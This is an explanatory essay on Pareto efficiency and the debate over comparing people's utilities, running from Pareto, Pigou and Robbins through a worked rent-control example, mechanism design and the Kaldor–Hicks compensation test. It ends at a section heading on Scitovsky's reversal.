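# Pareto efficiency and judging government intervention without comparing people's utilities

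## What Pareto efficiency measures

Pareto efficiency is a standard that economists use to judge social arrangements, such as a division of goods or a set of rules for renting out housing. An arrangement meets the standard when no feasible change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. "Better off" here means only that a person ranks one arrangement above another. Nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so the standard needs no common measure of welfare. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist and sociologist who worked out the idea between 1894 and 1906.

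Most government action helps some people and harms others. Under rent control, for example, a tenant keeps a cheap flat and the landlord forgoes income. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how much they can say about such a policy without weighing the tenant's gain against the landlord's loss. The American economist Murray Rothbard later proposed a stricter version of the Pareto standard, which counts only preferences that people show through their actions. Critics reply that it cannot be used to judge government action at all. Much of the argument is about what information a preference ranking contains.

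### Rankings and the numbers attached to them

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. An economist may represent this ranking with numbers, say 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. These numbers are ordinal utilities, which represent the order of her preferences but not their strength. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well, because they put the drinks in the same order. They don't imply that she likes tea fifty times as much as coffee, or that the step from coffee to tea matters more to her than the step from water to coffee. Applying any strictly increasing function to a set of ordinal utilities gives another set that represents the same preferences equally well.

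Cardinal utility contains more information than ordinal utility because the sizes of the differences between utility numbers are also meaningful. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but on both scales the rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. A cardinal scale can be changed only by moving its zero and changing the size of its unit.

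Neither ordinal nor cardinal utility numbers are enough on their own to make an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person's gain is larger, smaller or more important than another person's loss. This is obvious for ordinal numbers but easier to miss for cardinal ones. Even if two people each had a cardinal scale, somebody would still have to decide how many units on her scale equal one unit on his. A physicist can line up two thermometers using the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water. A. C. Pigou and Lionel Robbins disagreed about whether anything comparable could line up two people's utility scales.

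### Pigou's case for redistribution and Robbins's objection

The Cambridge economist Pigou made welfare economics a distinct branch of economics with *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He argued that moving income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must raise total satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He added the condition that the transfer should not shrink the community's total real income. The argument rests on the law of diminishing marginal utility, by which each additional unit of something adds less to a person's satisfaction the more of it they have.

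The law of diminishing marginal utility cannot by itself show that moving income from a rich man to a poor man raises their total satisfaction. Suppose each man's satisfaction equals the square root of his income, and the poor man has £100 and the rich man £2,500. If £21 moves from the rich man to the poor man, the poor man's satisfaction rises from 10 to 11 and the rich man's falls from 50 to about 49.8, so the total rises. Now suppose the rich man gets ten times as much satisfaction from any income. He still ranks incomes the same way and makes the same choices, and his marginal utility still diminishes, but his loss is now about 2.1, so the transfer lowers the total. The result depends on the factor of ten, and choosing that factor is an interpersonal comparison.

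Pigou limited his claim to people of similar temperament because he knew that differences in temperament could undermine it. He granted that if rich and poor were two races with different mental constitutions, the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful. He also considered the claim that a rich man's upbringing trains him to get more out of a thousand pounds than a poor man could. He answered that such differences wear off. People who suddenly have more money may spend it foolishly for a while, but they develop the capacity to enjoy it over time, especially once a new generation grows up. This is a sensible reply to a factual objection, but it assumes that somebody could find out how much enjoyment each man gets.

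Robbins, who held the chair of economics at the London School of Economics, denied that. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he laid out the redistribution argument step by step to find the error. The argument is that (1) the more a person has of anything, the less he values additional units, so (2) the more real income he has, the less he values additional income, so (3) a rich man's marginal utility of income is lower than a poor man's, so (4) transfers from rich to poor raise total utility. Steps 1 and 2 concern one person's own ranking. Step 3 puts two people on a single scale, which a law about one person's ranking does not support.

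Robbins illustrates the difference with two disagreements. Suppose two observers dispute whether A prefers one good to another at given prices. They can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. Suppose instead that they dispute whether A, on £1,000 a year, gets more satisfaction than B does on £2,000. Asking them wouldn't settle it, since each may claim to have more. Robbins remarked that examining their blood would test their blood, not their satisfaction. He was drawing on a passage by the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons, which Levy and Peart (2016) reproduce. Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that nobody would ever discover the difference so long as the ratio was the same in all directions. The tenfold factor in the calculation above is an example, because it changes the total without changing anything the rich man does.

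Robbins did not deny that people compare satisfactions every day. He observed that Western democracies, for purposes of public finance, assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, but he called this a convention. If a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, others could call the view hateful but could not prove it false.

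The American economist Irving Fisher had already made a practical case for comparing people's utilities in *Economic Essays*. He wrote that we may not know what goes on in a dog's mind, but we can tell from its behaviour when it is hungry, and we read other human beings better still. Robbins answered in a footnote that Fisher had solved his problem only by making a conventional assumption, and that it helps nobody to pretend such assumptions have scientific backing. Fisher's example does seem to fall short of what he needed, because a dog's behaviour may well show that it is hungry, or hungrier than it was an hour ago, but it is harder to tell whether the dog is hungrier than a cat.

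Robbins's objection to comparing people's utilities is easy to overstate. In the first edition of the *Essay* he wrote that the part of public finance theory dealing with "social utility" "goes by the board", but in the second edition (1935) it merely "must assume a different significance". Replying to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, Robbins (1938) began *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by stressing that the practical implications of their differences were slight. In that reply, which Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length, he described his own attitude to politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said he found most political calculations that do not treat people as equals morally revolting. He accepted that economists would make comparisons, but wanted them to state the assumption: *if* people have equal capacity for satisfaction,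 then social welfare has increased. That assumption comes from outside economics, and he thought its justification was more ethical than scientific.

*On the Role of Values in Economic Science* (Scarantino 2009) documents that many economists of the 1930s rejected even this. By 1939, though, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, were building a "new welfare economics" meant to avoid comparing people's utilities.

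Pigou returned to the question near the end of his career. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he conceded that satisfactions cannot be measured in cardinal numbers, but denied that this makes them incomparable. A person can judge one thing greater than another without having a number for either, and it is not nonsense to say that A is happier than B. As for how anyone could know this, Pigou argued by analogy that people who turn out much alike in the respects observers can test are probably much alike in other respects too. Nobody can prove this, but everyone is quite sure that other people exist without being able to prove that either.

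That is a good argument for thinking the ordinary belief reasonable, but it does not provide what Robbins said was missing, a way to settle the matter with someone who denies the belief. It is also about groups. Pigou was willing to presume that a given amount of goods brings similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds, but he expressly did not presume this of "any one man and any other". The argument therefore offers little help in a dispute between one landlord and one tenant.

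According to the same article, an economist who gives up interpersonal comparisons can still say that a group's welfare has increased if one person has more of something, nobody has less of anything, and their desires have not changed. The economist can say nothing about transfers between richer and poorer people. The test for a welfare increase is essentially Pareto's criterion, and Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, credited Robbins with bringing it back into economics.

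### Pareto's criterion

Pareto had arrived at the criterion almost forty years before Robbins wrote, and he too did so because colleagues objected to adding up different people's utilities. According to *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013), Pareto published a proof in 1894 that free competition maximises a society's "ophelimity", his word for a thing's capacity to satisfy a person's desire. The proof summed the ophelimities of different individuals. Two fellow economists, Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone, objected that these were different kinds of quantity and could not be added together.

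Pareto then reworked the proof. He considered a small change in the method of production and calculated its effect on each person as an amount of one chosen good. Since everybody gets some satisfaction from a little more of that good, a positive figure means the person gains and a negative figure means the person loses. Ophelimity for the whole group has certainly risen if all the figures are positive, and certainly fallen if all are negative. If the signs are mixed, some people gain and others lose, and there is no common unit for comparing their ophelimities.

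Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) contains the definition that made him famous. In the French wording reproduced by La finance pour tous, a financial education site, the members of a group enjoy maximum ophelimity when it is impossible to move a very short distance from their position in a way that raises everyone's ophelimity or lowers everyone's. Any small move therefore benefits some of them and hurts others. Later economists dropped the restriction to small moves and allowed for people whom a change does not affect.

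The modern criterion uses three definitions. Let x and y be feasible states of affairs, and let uᵢ(x) be person i's ordinal utility in state x, so a higher number means only that the person ranks the state higher.

- A move from x to y is a *Pareto improvement* if uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one. At least one person is better off and nobody is worse off, each by their own ranking.
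- A state x is *Pareto efficient* if there is no feasible y such that the move from x to y is a Pareto improvement.
- Two states x and y are *Pareto-unranked* if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for some person i and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for some other person j. Some people prefer the first state and others prefer the second.

Each inequality here compares the same person's utility under two outcomes, so the definitions don't require comparing utilities between people. Replacing anyone's utilities with different numbers in the same order would leave all three conclusions unchanged.

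"Pareto improvement" describes a change from one state to another, while "Pareto efficient" describes a single state judged against all other feasible states. People often confuse the two, and dividing $100 between two people shows why they shouldn't. Suppose each person cares only about their own share and prefers more to less. The pair (50, 50) denotes an equal split.

Every division that hands out the whole $100 is Pareto efficient, including (50, 50), (99, 1) and (100, 0), because giving one person more would mean giving the other less. The state (40, 40), which leaves $20 unallocated, is inefficient because (50, 50) is feasible and both people prefer it. Moving from (40, 40) to (100, 0) replaces an inefficient state with an efficient one, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the second person loses $40. A Pareto improvement can also end in an inefficient state, as the move from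 (40, 40) to (45, 45) does.

The ranking is also incomplete, because the Pareto criterion often neither puts two states in order nor ranks them as tied. For example, all the divisions that use up the $100 are unranked against each other. Being unranked is not the same as being equally good. The states (40, 40) and (100, 0) are unranked. If they were equally good, then (45, 45), which is better than (40, 40), would also have to be better than (100, 0). But (45, 45) is not better than (100, 0), because the first person prefers to have $100.

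These results depend on what the two people want. If the first person would rather have $90 and see the other get $10 than keep all $100, then (90, 10) is a Pareto improvement on (100, 0), so (100, 0) is not efficient. The economist Melvin Reder, whom Rothbard quotes, complained that once envy counts, we can't even say that welfare rises when everyone has more of every commodity.

Pareto understood that his result did not determine who should get what. His theorem concerned production, and he stressed that liberals and socialists could accept it equally. In one of his examples, which Mornati reports, a man named Caius has 10 units of ophelimity and the rest of society has 90. Raising Caius to 20 by changing methods of production would leave the others with 60, while a direct transfer would leave them with 80. The transfer is better because Caius does equally well and the others do better.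 Pareto was still adding people's ophelimities together when he devised the example, but this comparison does not require adding them. The criterion does not determine whether Caius ought to have 20 in the first place.

According to Mornati, Pareto supported free trade and took up the subject to show that a liberal economy is better than one with a large role for the state, but he found that pure economics alone could not establish this.

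### One flat and two possible tenants

A housing example shows how the criterion applies to a government policy. A landlord owns one flat and would accept no less than $600 a month for it. Two people want it. Ana would pay up to $1,000 a month and Ben up to $1,600.

Without rent control, Ben rents the flat for $1,500. Ana will not pay that much, so she lives elsewhere. With rent control, the law caps the rent at $800. Ana is the sitting tenant, so she rents the flat for $800, and the law forbids her to sublet it.

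A tenant's surplus is the money value of the flat to that tenant minus the rent, and the landlord's surplus is the rent minus the least he would accept. Without rent control, the landlord's surplus is 1,500 − 600 = $900 and Ben's is 1,600 − 1,500 = $100. Under the ceiling, the landlord's surplus is 800 − 600 = $200 and Ana's is 1,000 − 800 = $200. Whoever goes without the flat has zero surplus.

| Monthly surplus | Landlord | Ana | Ben |
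|---|---|---|---|
| No control: Ben rents at $1,500 | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| Ceiling of $800: Ana is the tenant | $200 | $200 | $0 |

If each of the three cares only about their own surplus, the Pareto criterion allows comparing the figures within a column to see which state that person prefers. The landlord prefers no control ($900 against $200), as does Ben ($100 against $0), while Ana prefers the ceiling ($200 against $0). Adding the figures across a row is part of the compensation test, and the Pareto criterion does not allow it.

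Lifting the ceiling would therefore make Ana worse off, and imposing it would make the landlord and Ben worse off. Neither change is a Pareto improvement, so the two states are Pareto-unranked. It does not matter that two of the three people are worse off under the ceiling, because the criterion does not depend on how many people gain or lose. Nor does it matter whether Ana is poor and the landlord rich, though Pigou would have considered that relevant.

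## How a policy can be inefficient when its repeal would harm someone

Rent control can be inefficient even though repealing it would not be a Pareto improvement. Repeal is only one alternative, and rent control is inefficient if any feasible alternative would be a Pareto improvement.

### Buying out the tenant

Suppose Ben takes over the flat and pays the landlord $900 and Ana $400 each month. Ben would have paid up to $1,600, so his surplus is $1,600 − $900 − $400 = $300. The landlord's surplus is $900 − $600 = $300. Ana lives elsewhere and has an extra $400 a month.

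| Monthly surplus | Landlord | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of $800: Ana is the tenant | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Repeal: Ben rents at $1,500 | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| Buyout: Ben pays the landlord $900 and Ana $400 | $300 | $400 | $300 |

All three people prefer the buyout to the ceiling, so the controlled state is inefficient. We can conclude this without deciding whether the landlord's extra $100 matters more than Ana's extra $200.

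Many other buyouts would work too. To be no worse off, the landlord needs at least the $800 he gets now, and Ana needs at least $200, her surplus under the ceiling. Ben would pay up to $1,600 in all, which leaves $600 for the three of them to divide as they like. If Ben took the flat and kept the $400 meant for Ana, she would be worse off, so the change would not be a Pareto improvement. Under the compensation test, it would be enough that he could have paid her.

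The argument relies on hypothetical preferences, meaning preferences about choices people have not faced. Nobody has offered Ana $400 a month to leave, and the law would not let her accept it from a subtenant. The claim that she would take the money is an inference from the $1,000 she would pay for the flat. It could be wrong, because people sometimes want more money to give up a home than they could have paid to get it. If Ana would not leave for less than $900, Ben would have to pay $1,700 to satisfy both her and the landlord, which is more than the flat is worth to him. No buyout would then be possible, and the controlled state would be efficient.

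Rothbard held that economists may not use such hypothetical preferences, because choices that people never make reveal nothing. In *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* (1999), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that everyone knows by introspection that they have preferences they never act on. A shopper who sees only one price for a product still knows whether she would buy it at other prices. This shows that hypothetical preferences exist, but an economist cannot share Ana's introspection to learn what hers are. Robbins, however, thought observers could settle questions of this kind by asking the person or by making the offer and watching what she does.

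The argument also needs the buyout to be feasible, and economists disagree about what that means.

### What counts as feasible

Making a deal takes time and money. Dahlman (1979), in *The Problem of Externality*, sorts these transaction costs into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. Ben has to find out that Ana might leave. The three of them have to agree on how to divide the $600. Ben also needs some assurance that Ana will leave once he has paid her, and Ana needs some assurance that the payments will continue after she leaves.

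If all this costs Ben $150 a month, his surplus from the buyout falls from $300 to $150 and everyone still gains. If it costs more than $600 a month, no division of the money leaves all three at least as well off as before. It is therefore reasonable to count transaction costs, and doing so can change whether the policy is judged inefficient.

The economist Harold Demsetz complained that his colleagues often forgot to count the costs of operating a market. *The Exchange and Enforcement of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1964) gives the example of free parking at a shopping centre. Charging for parking would reduce the number of spaces the centre needs, but collecting the charge costs money. Where land is cheap, building extra spaces may cost less than rationing them by price. The missing price looks like a market failure only if we assume that charging costs nothing. In a 1969 article quoted in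 the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one. He wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other instead.

This is good advice, but the same reasoning can make any existing arrangement seem efficient. Dahlman considers a steel mill whose smoke dirties a neighbour's laundry. If the launderer could have paid the mill to reduce the smoke for less than clean linen is worth to him, he would have done so. Since the smoke is still there, a deal must have been too expensive, and the smoke is therefore efficient. Dahlman summarises this argument as "if it exists it must be optimal" and expects many economists to find the conclusion unpalatable. An economist who treats every transaction cost as a fixed constraint, including the cost of changing the law, would have to call rent control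 efficient while it lasts and its repeal efficient once it happens.

Israel Kirzner, like Rothbard an economist of the Austrian school, called this "Panglossian paralysis", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that he lives in the best of all possible worlds. In *The meaning of market process*, Kirzner (1992) tries to avoid it by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a farmer and an engineer could both gain by trading food for labour, but don't. If they don't trade because finding each other would cost too much, nothing has gone wrong. But they may instead have overlooked an available opportunity, without considering whether to look for it. Kirzner calls this genuine error. Since no cost explains the error, correcting it is an improvement even after all costs are counted. He would judge institutions by how well they lead people to discover such errors.

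Caplan doubts that genuine error is a separate category. He argues that alertness to opportunities is a skill that people have in different amounts and can try to acquire, and that people's surprise at a discovery may only mean they thought it unlikely. If Caplan is right, Kirzner's reply fails. Even if it succeeds, it gives the Pareto criterion limited support, because Kirzner thinks dispersed knowledge makes it hard to attach any meaning to the efficiency of a whole society.

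The main problem with the flat is the ban on subletting, not error. Ana and Ben may know all about the deal but be unable to make it because it is illegal. Dahlman quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's point that bargaining can fail to correct a misallocation either because transactions cost money or because the legal structure prevents it. A legislature can remove a ban on subletting, even though it cannot abolish the cost of negotiating.

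It is therefore useful to compare rules that somebody could put into effect, including the costs of operating under each. Suppose the legislature kept the $800 ceiling and the ban on subletting but let a landlord and a sitting tenant waive both by agreement. Ana could refuse any offer and stay where she is, the landlord could also refuse, and Ben would not have to make an offer. Each of them could end up worse off only by misjudging a deal they had chosen to make. If bargaining costs less than $600 a month, all three would prefer some deal to the present arrangement.

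A family hoping to get Ana's flat at the controlled rent when she moves out might still object, because it would lose its chance if Ben took over the lease at a higher rent. The change would then be a Pareto improvement only if somebody compensated that family too. The example avoids this problem because it includes only three people, whereas real housing policies affect many more.

### When people can hide what they would accept

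So far the reader has known everyone's figures. Ana and Ben may not know each other's, and each has a reason to conceal them.

Suppose the landlord has agreed to accept $900 from Ben, and Ana would leave for anything over $200 a month. Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to be willing to pay $1,600 or $2,200 in total, which would leave up to $700 or $1,300 for her after he pays the landlord. If she can make only one demand, asking for $700 gains her $500 for certain (ignoring the dollar or so needed to make him agree). Asking for $1,300 gains her $1,100 half the time, or $550 on average. If she goes by the average, she asks for $1,300. Ben is actually willing to pay her only $700, so he refuses and the buyout fails.

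A different procedure would have saved the deal. If a mediator had proposed that Ben pay Ana $400, both would have accepted, whichever type Ben was. A failed negotiation is therefore not enough to show that hidden information made the deal impossible; one must also rule out every other procedure.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such procedures, provides a way of doing this. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives an example in which no procedure can guarantee success. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Both could gain from trading unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

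A mediator might ask the buyer and seller for their values and set a price halfway between them, but the seller can gain by lying. If both tell the truth, a seller whose value is $0 gets $10 or $50, an average of $30. If he instead claims that his value is $80, he sells only to a buyer who reports $100, which happens half the time, and the price is $90. He then gets $45 on average.

An incentive-compatible procedure is one in which each person does best by telling the truth when the others do. In Myerson's example, the incentive-compatible procedure that loses the fewest trades still sometimes cancels trades that would benefit both sides. When only one side is eager to trade, the mediator calls off the deal one time in six and otherwise sets the price at the reluctant side's value. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth. As a result, one time in twelve, two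 people who could both have gained don't trade. An observer who knew both values would call that inefficient, but no procedure that has to rely on what people choose to report can do better.

This led economists to apply the idea of efficiency to rules as well as to outcomes. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six versions of it. The versions differ in whether people judge a rule before they know their own circumstances, after they know their own but not other people's, or after everything is known, and in whether the comparison accounts for people's incentives to lie. When people know only their own circumstances and incentives are counted, a rule is efficient if no other rule that gives no one a reason to lie would be preferred by every person, whatever their private circumstances. These comparisons require each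 person to rank uncertain prospects, not just definite outcomes, but they don't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an efficient rule that everyone might still vote to reject. This is possible because the definition of efficiency covers all the circumstances people might have been in, while people vote only in their actual circumstances.

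Under rent control, hidden information weakens the claim that the flat should go to Ben, because an economist who doesn't know how much he and Ana value it cannot say that it should. A fixed payment works every time only if both Ana and Ben would accept it in every case where a deal is worthwhile. Suppose Ana might want either $200 or $900 to leave, and Ben might have either $700 or $1,300 to offer. Any payment under $900 would then sometimes be too little for Ana, and any payment over $700 would sometimes be too much for Ben. With some figures, such as those in Myerson's example, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal. Hidden information is a much weaker defence of the ban on making deals. In another of Myerson's procedures, which also loses some good trades, an eager trader expects to gain about $28 and a reluctant one about $3. If the law banned trade, none of them would gain anything.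 A ban is therefore inefficient even by the more forgiving standard, unless running the procedure costs more than it is worth or the deal hurts somebody else.

Who owns the object at the start also affects whether it ends up with the person who would pay more for it. If the person whose value is $20 or $100 owns it, and the other person wants to buy, a mediator can ensure this always happens by proposing a price of $50. Rent control similarly changes the starting point for bargaining by giving Ana a right to stay in the flat. This might make the flat harder to transfer even if the law let her sell that right.

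### The same test applied to markets

The argument against rent control does not depend on the government being responsible for it. Economists have used the same reasoning to defend and to criticise markets.

The main result in favour of free markets is the first welfare theorem, which grew out of Pareto's own work on free competition. By this theorem, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if there is a market for everything people care about, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, each is too small to influence prices, and everyone wants at least a little more of something.

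To prove this, suppose that some feasible rearrangement of a competitive equilibrium made someone better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must be getting things that cost more than she could afford at the market prices, because otherwise she would have bought them already. Everyone else must be getting things that cost at least their whole income, because otherwise they could have bought something they liked better. Adding up these market values, rather than people's satisfactions, shows that the new arrangement costs more than everybody's combined income. But that income equals the value of all the resources people own plus the profits of all the firms, and the firms are already making as much profit as they can at those prices. The economy therefore can't produce goods worth more than that total, so the rearrangement isn't feasible.

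Real markets do not meet these conditions. Steel mills pollute without paying for it, and buyers often cannot tell good products from bad. A market outcome is constrained Pareto efficient if a government facing the same gaps in information and markets as everyone else could not make a Pareto improvement. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) concluded that market outcomes are rarely constrained Pareto efficient.

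Their method is close to the buyout. They imagine the government introducing a small tax and paying every household just enough to leave it exactly as well off as before. If there is any money left over, the original outcome was inefficient, because the government could use the surplus to make somebody better off. Price changes drop out of the calculation, since what buyers lose from a higher price sellers gain in dollars. What remains is

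dR/dt = Π − B,

where R is the government's revenue after compensation and t is the tax, starting from zero. Π is the effect on firms' profits of changes in things that no individual firm or household controls, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. B is the extra money households need to make up for the same changes, and is negative if the changes benefit them. Unless Π and B happen to cancel out, some small tax or subsidy can make everyone better off.

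One example is a labour market in which firms hire from a pool of workers but can't tell good workers from bad ones. A firm's profits depend on the average quality of the pool, but a worker deciding whether to join has no reason to consider that average. A small tax or subsidy that draws in better workers raises every firm's profits. Those workers were nearly indifferent about joining, so the change does them almost no harm.

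This is a strong result, but it depends on which transfers the government can make. Greenwald and Stiglitz assume that it can adjust payments to each household. They acknowledge that otherwise the formula for the best tax would need distributional weights, which are a form of interpersonal comparison. They also leave out politics, and note that critics may therefore deny that they have shown an improvement is possible. Other economists had found such markets to be constrained efficient under seemingly general conditions. In *Information and economic efficiency*, Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994) attribute this conflict to differences in the assumptions.

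A government that wanted to buy out every rent-controlled tenant in a city would also have trouble setting the payments. If it paid each tenant $400 a month and made them leave, anyone who valued staying at $500 a month would be worse off. If it asked tenants to name their price, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Three neighbours and a flood wall

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Flood protection is a standard example. Suppose three neighbours live beside a river. A $900 wall would protect all of them, and each would pay up to $500 for it.

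None of the three will build the wall alone, because it costs more than it is worth to any one of them. Two of them could pay $450 each and come out $50 ahead, but the third would then get $500 worth of protection for nothing, so each would rather be the third. If they all wait for the other two to pay, nobody builds the wall.

Now the government taxes each neighbour $300 and builds the wall. Each gets protection worth $500, so each is $200 better off. The tax and the wall together are a Pareto improvement over having no wall, so the market outcome was inefficient.

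The tax makes all three neighbours better off only if the wall would not be built without it. They might fund the wall themselves by each pledging $300 on condition that the other two do the same, since anyone who refused would lose the wall and the $200 gain from it. Such an agreement is harder to organise among three hundred households. If two of the neighbours would have paid for the wall by themselves, the tax would reduce the third's gain from $500 to $200, and he would have good reason to object.

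To be sure the tax leaves everyone better off, the government must also know how much each person values the wall. If one neighbour valued it at only $200, a $300 tax would leave him $100 worse off. Taxes of $150 for him and $375 for each of the others would still pay for the wall and leave everyone better off. But once people learn that their taxes depend on how much they say they value something, they will understate it. Caplan, who defends the theory of public goods against Rothbard, concedes that economists applying it have too often ignored the possibility that a supposed public good is worth less to people than it costs.

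As with the flat, somebody must also be able to make the improvement for less than it is worth. Dahlman argues that calling a market outcome inefficient assumes that the government can do better, which theory alone can't prove. For the wall, the tax must cost less to administer than the $200 each neighbour stands to gain. The government may also have trouble acting at all, since good government is itself partly a public good that citizens would like others to provide.

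Anyone who excuses the missing wall because bargaining is expensive should be prepared to excuse rent control for the same reason. A critic of markets who assumes that the government is well informed and collects taxes at no cost has little basis for objecting when others assume that Ben and Ana can bargain at no cost.

### Too many efficient states

Both repeal and the buyout are efficient in the housing example. If Ben keeps the flat, one person can gain only by getting money from one of the others. Transferring the flat to Ana would not help. Starting from repeal, for example, she would have to pay the landlord $1,500 and Ben $100 to leave them no worse off, but she would pay at most $1,000.

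There are many other efficient states. Ben could pay the landlord $1,150 and Ana $250, leaving surpluses of $550 for the landlord, $250 for Ana and $200 for himself. All three would still prefer this to the ceiling, but the landlord would be better off than under the original buyout, and Ana and Ben would be worse off. The neighbours could pay for their wall with taxes of $100, $400 and $400 instead of $300 each. Even Myerson's traders have several efficient procedures, some better for eager traders and some better for reluctant ones.

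The Pareto criterion provides no way of choosing among these. It also doesn't rank the ceiling against repeal, so the inefficiency of rent control is not an argument for repeal. Moving from the buyout to repeal would give the landlord another $600 a month and cost Ana $400 and Ben $200. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much weight each person's money should get.

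## The compensation test and the comparisons it makes

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and harm others, without deciding how much each person's gain or loss matters. Under their compensation test, a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Repealing rent control harms Ana, so it is not a Pareto improvement, but it passes this test easily.

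### Kaldor, Hicks and the Corn Laws

Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. The repeal helped people who bought bread but harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued that economists could say the community gained more than the landowners lost only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Robbins thought there was no scientific basis for treating them as equal.

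Kaldor replied that the comparison was unnecessary. He wrote that the economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffered. Whether the landlords should actually be compensated was "a political question". *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, reproduces the passage.

Hicks (1939) developed the idea a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared judging an economy to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could substitute her own thermometer and praise whatever she thought good for society, which Hicks called the way of the prophet and the social reformer. She could also combine the readings, as Pigou had. But combining them requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over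 another, noting that equal weights are only one possible set.

Kaldor looked for Pareto improvements. Few reforms qualify by themselves, because almost any reform changes prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other. Hicks therefore counted a reform as a "permitted reorganisation" if the losers could be compensated and a net advantage would still remain. He held that an economy falls short of its optimum as long as such a reform is available.

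This is a sensible way to define inefficiency, and it resembles the argument about buying Ana out. But calling a reform an improvement when the losers get nothing is a further claim. Hicks knew that reformers had usually left the losers uncompensated, and he wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation. But he did not think losers should always receive it, because whether they should is a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict.

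### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Cost-benefit analysis applies the compensation test in money. The analyst estimates each person's gain or loss in dollars and adds up the results.

To find out whether the gainers could compensate the losers, the analyst needs to know the most the gainers would give up to get the change (their willingness to pay) and the least the losers would take in return for accepting it (their willingness to accept). Economists call these amounts compensating variations.

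In the housing example, repeal gives the landlord another $700 and Ben $100, and costs Ana $200. The total is

700 + 100 − 200 = $600 a month,

so repeal passes. The landlord could pay Ana $300 out of his gain and all three would be ahead. Introducing rent control where there was none would fail, because Ana would pay at most $200 for it and the other two would need $800.

These figures assume that Ana would accept $200 to give up a tenancy she would pay $200 to get. The two amounts can differ, partly because what people can afford limits what they would pay but not what they would demand. Suppose again that Ana would not leave for less than $900. Repeal then fails the test, because the others' $800 gain does not cover her loss. But if there were no rent control to begin with, she would still pay only $200 to bring it in, so introducing it would fail too, and the test would not justify changing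 whichever rule was in force.

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes the same gap between what a person gains from a change and what he loses when it is reversed, and says this "should puzzle and disturb the reader". An analyst could remove the gap by using willingness to pay to measure losses as well as gains. Repeal would then pass the test, but $200 would not compensate Ana.

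Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. Ben may offer more than Ana for the flat because he wants it more or because he is richer. If Ana inherited some money and became willing to pay $1,700, total surplus would be larger with her in the flat than with Ben, even if neither felt any differently about living there.

### The loss in a supply and demand diagram

The $600 also appears in a supply and demand diagram, with monthly rent on the vertical axis and the number of flats on the horizontal. The demand curve runs through the possible tenants in order of how much they would pay. Here it has two steps, one at $1,600 for Ben and one at $1,000 for Ana. The supply curve starts at the landlord's minimum of $600 and becomes vertical after one flat, because he has no more to let.

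The total surplus is the gap between what the tenant would pay and what the landlord would accept. It is $1,600 − $600 = $1,000 with Ben in the flat and $1,000 − $600 = $400 with Ana. The loss is therefore $600, which is also the height of the drop from Ben's step to Ana's. The rent does not affect the total because it only divides the surplus between landlord and tenant.

Textbook diagrams of a price ceiling usually show a different loss. Suppose a second landlord would let his flat for $900 or more, and someone else would pay $1,200 for it. With a ceiling of $800, the flat stays empty and $300 of surplus disappears. In a large market, losses like this form a triangle between the demand and supply curves. Economists usually draw this triangle assuming that the flats still on the market go to the people who would pay most for them, so it leaves out the $600 loss in the first example. There,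 the number of flats stays the same, but the only one goes to someone who would pay less for it than another person would.

Hicks defended adding surpluses together in this way. He treated consumers' surplus as the compensation people would need to stay as satisfied as before if a good were no longer available. Finding that amount doesn't require measuring utility or comparing it between people. He acknowledged that the amount is not exactly the area under an ordinary demand curve, but thought the difference was usually slight.

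### Scitovsky's reversal

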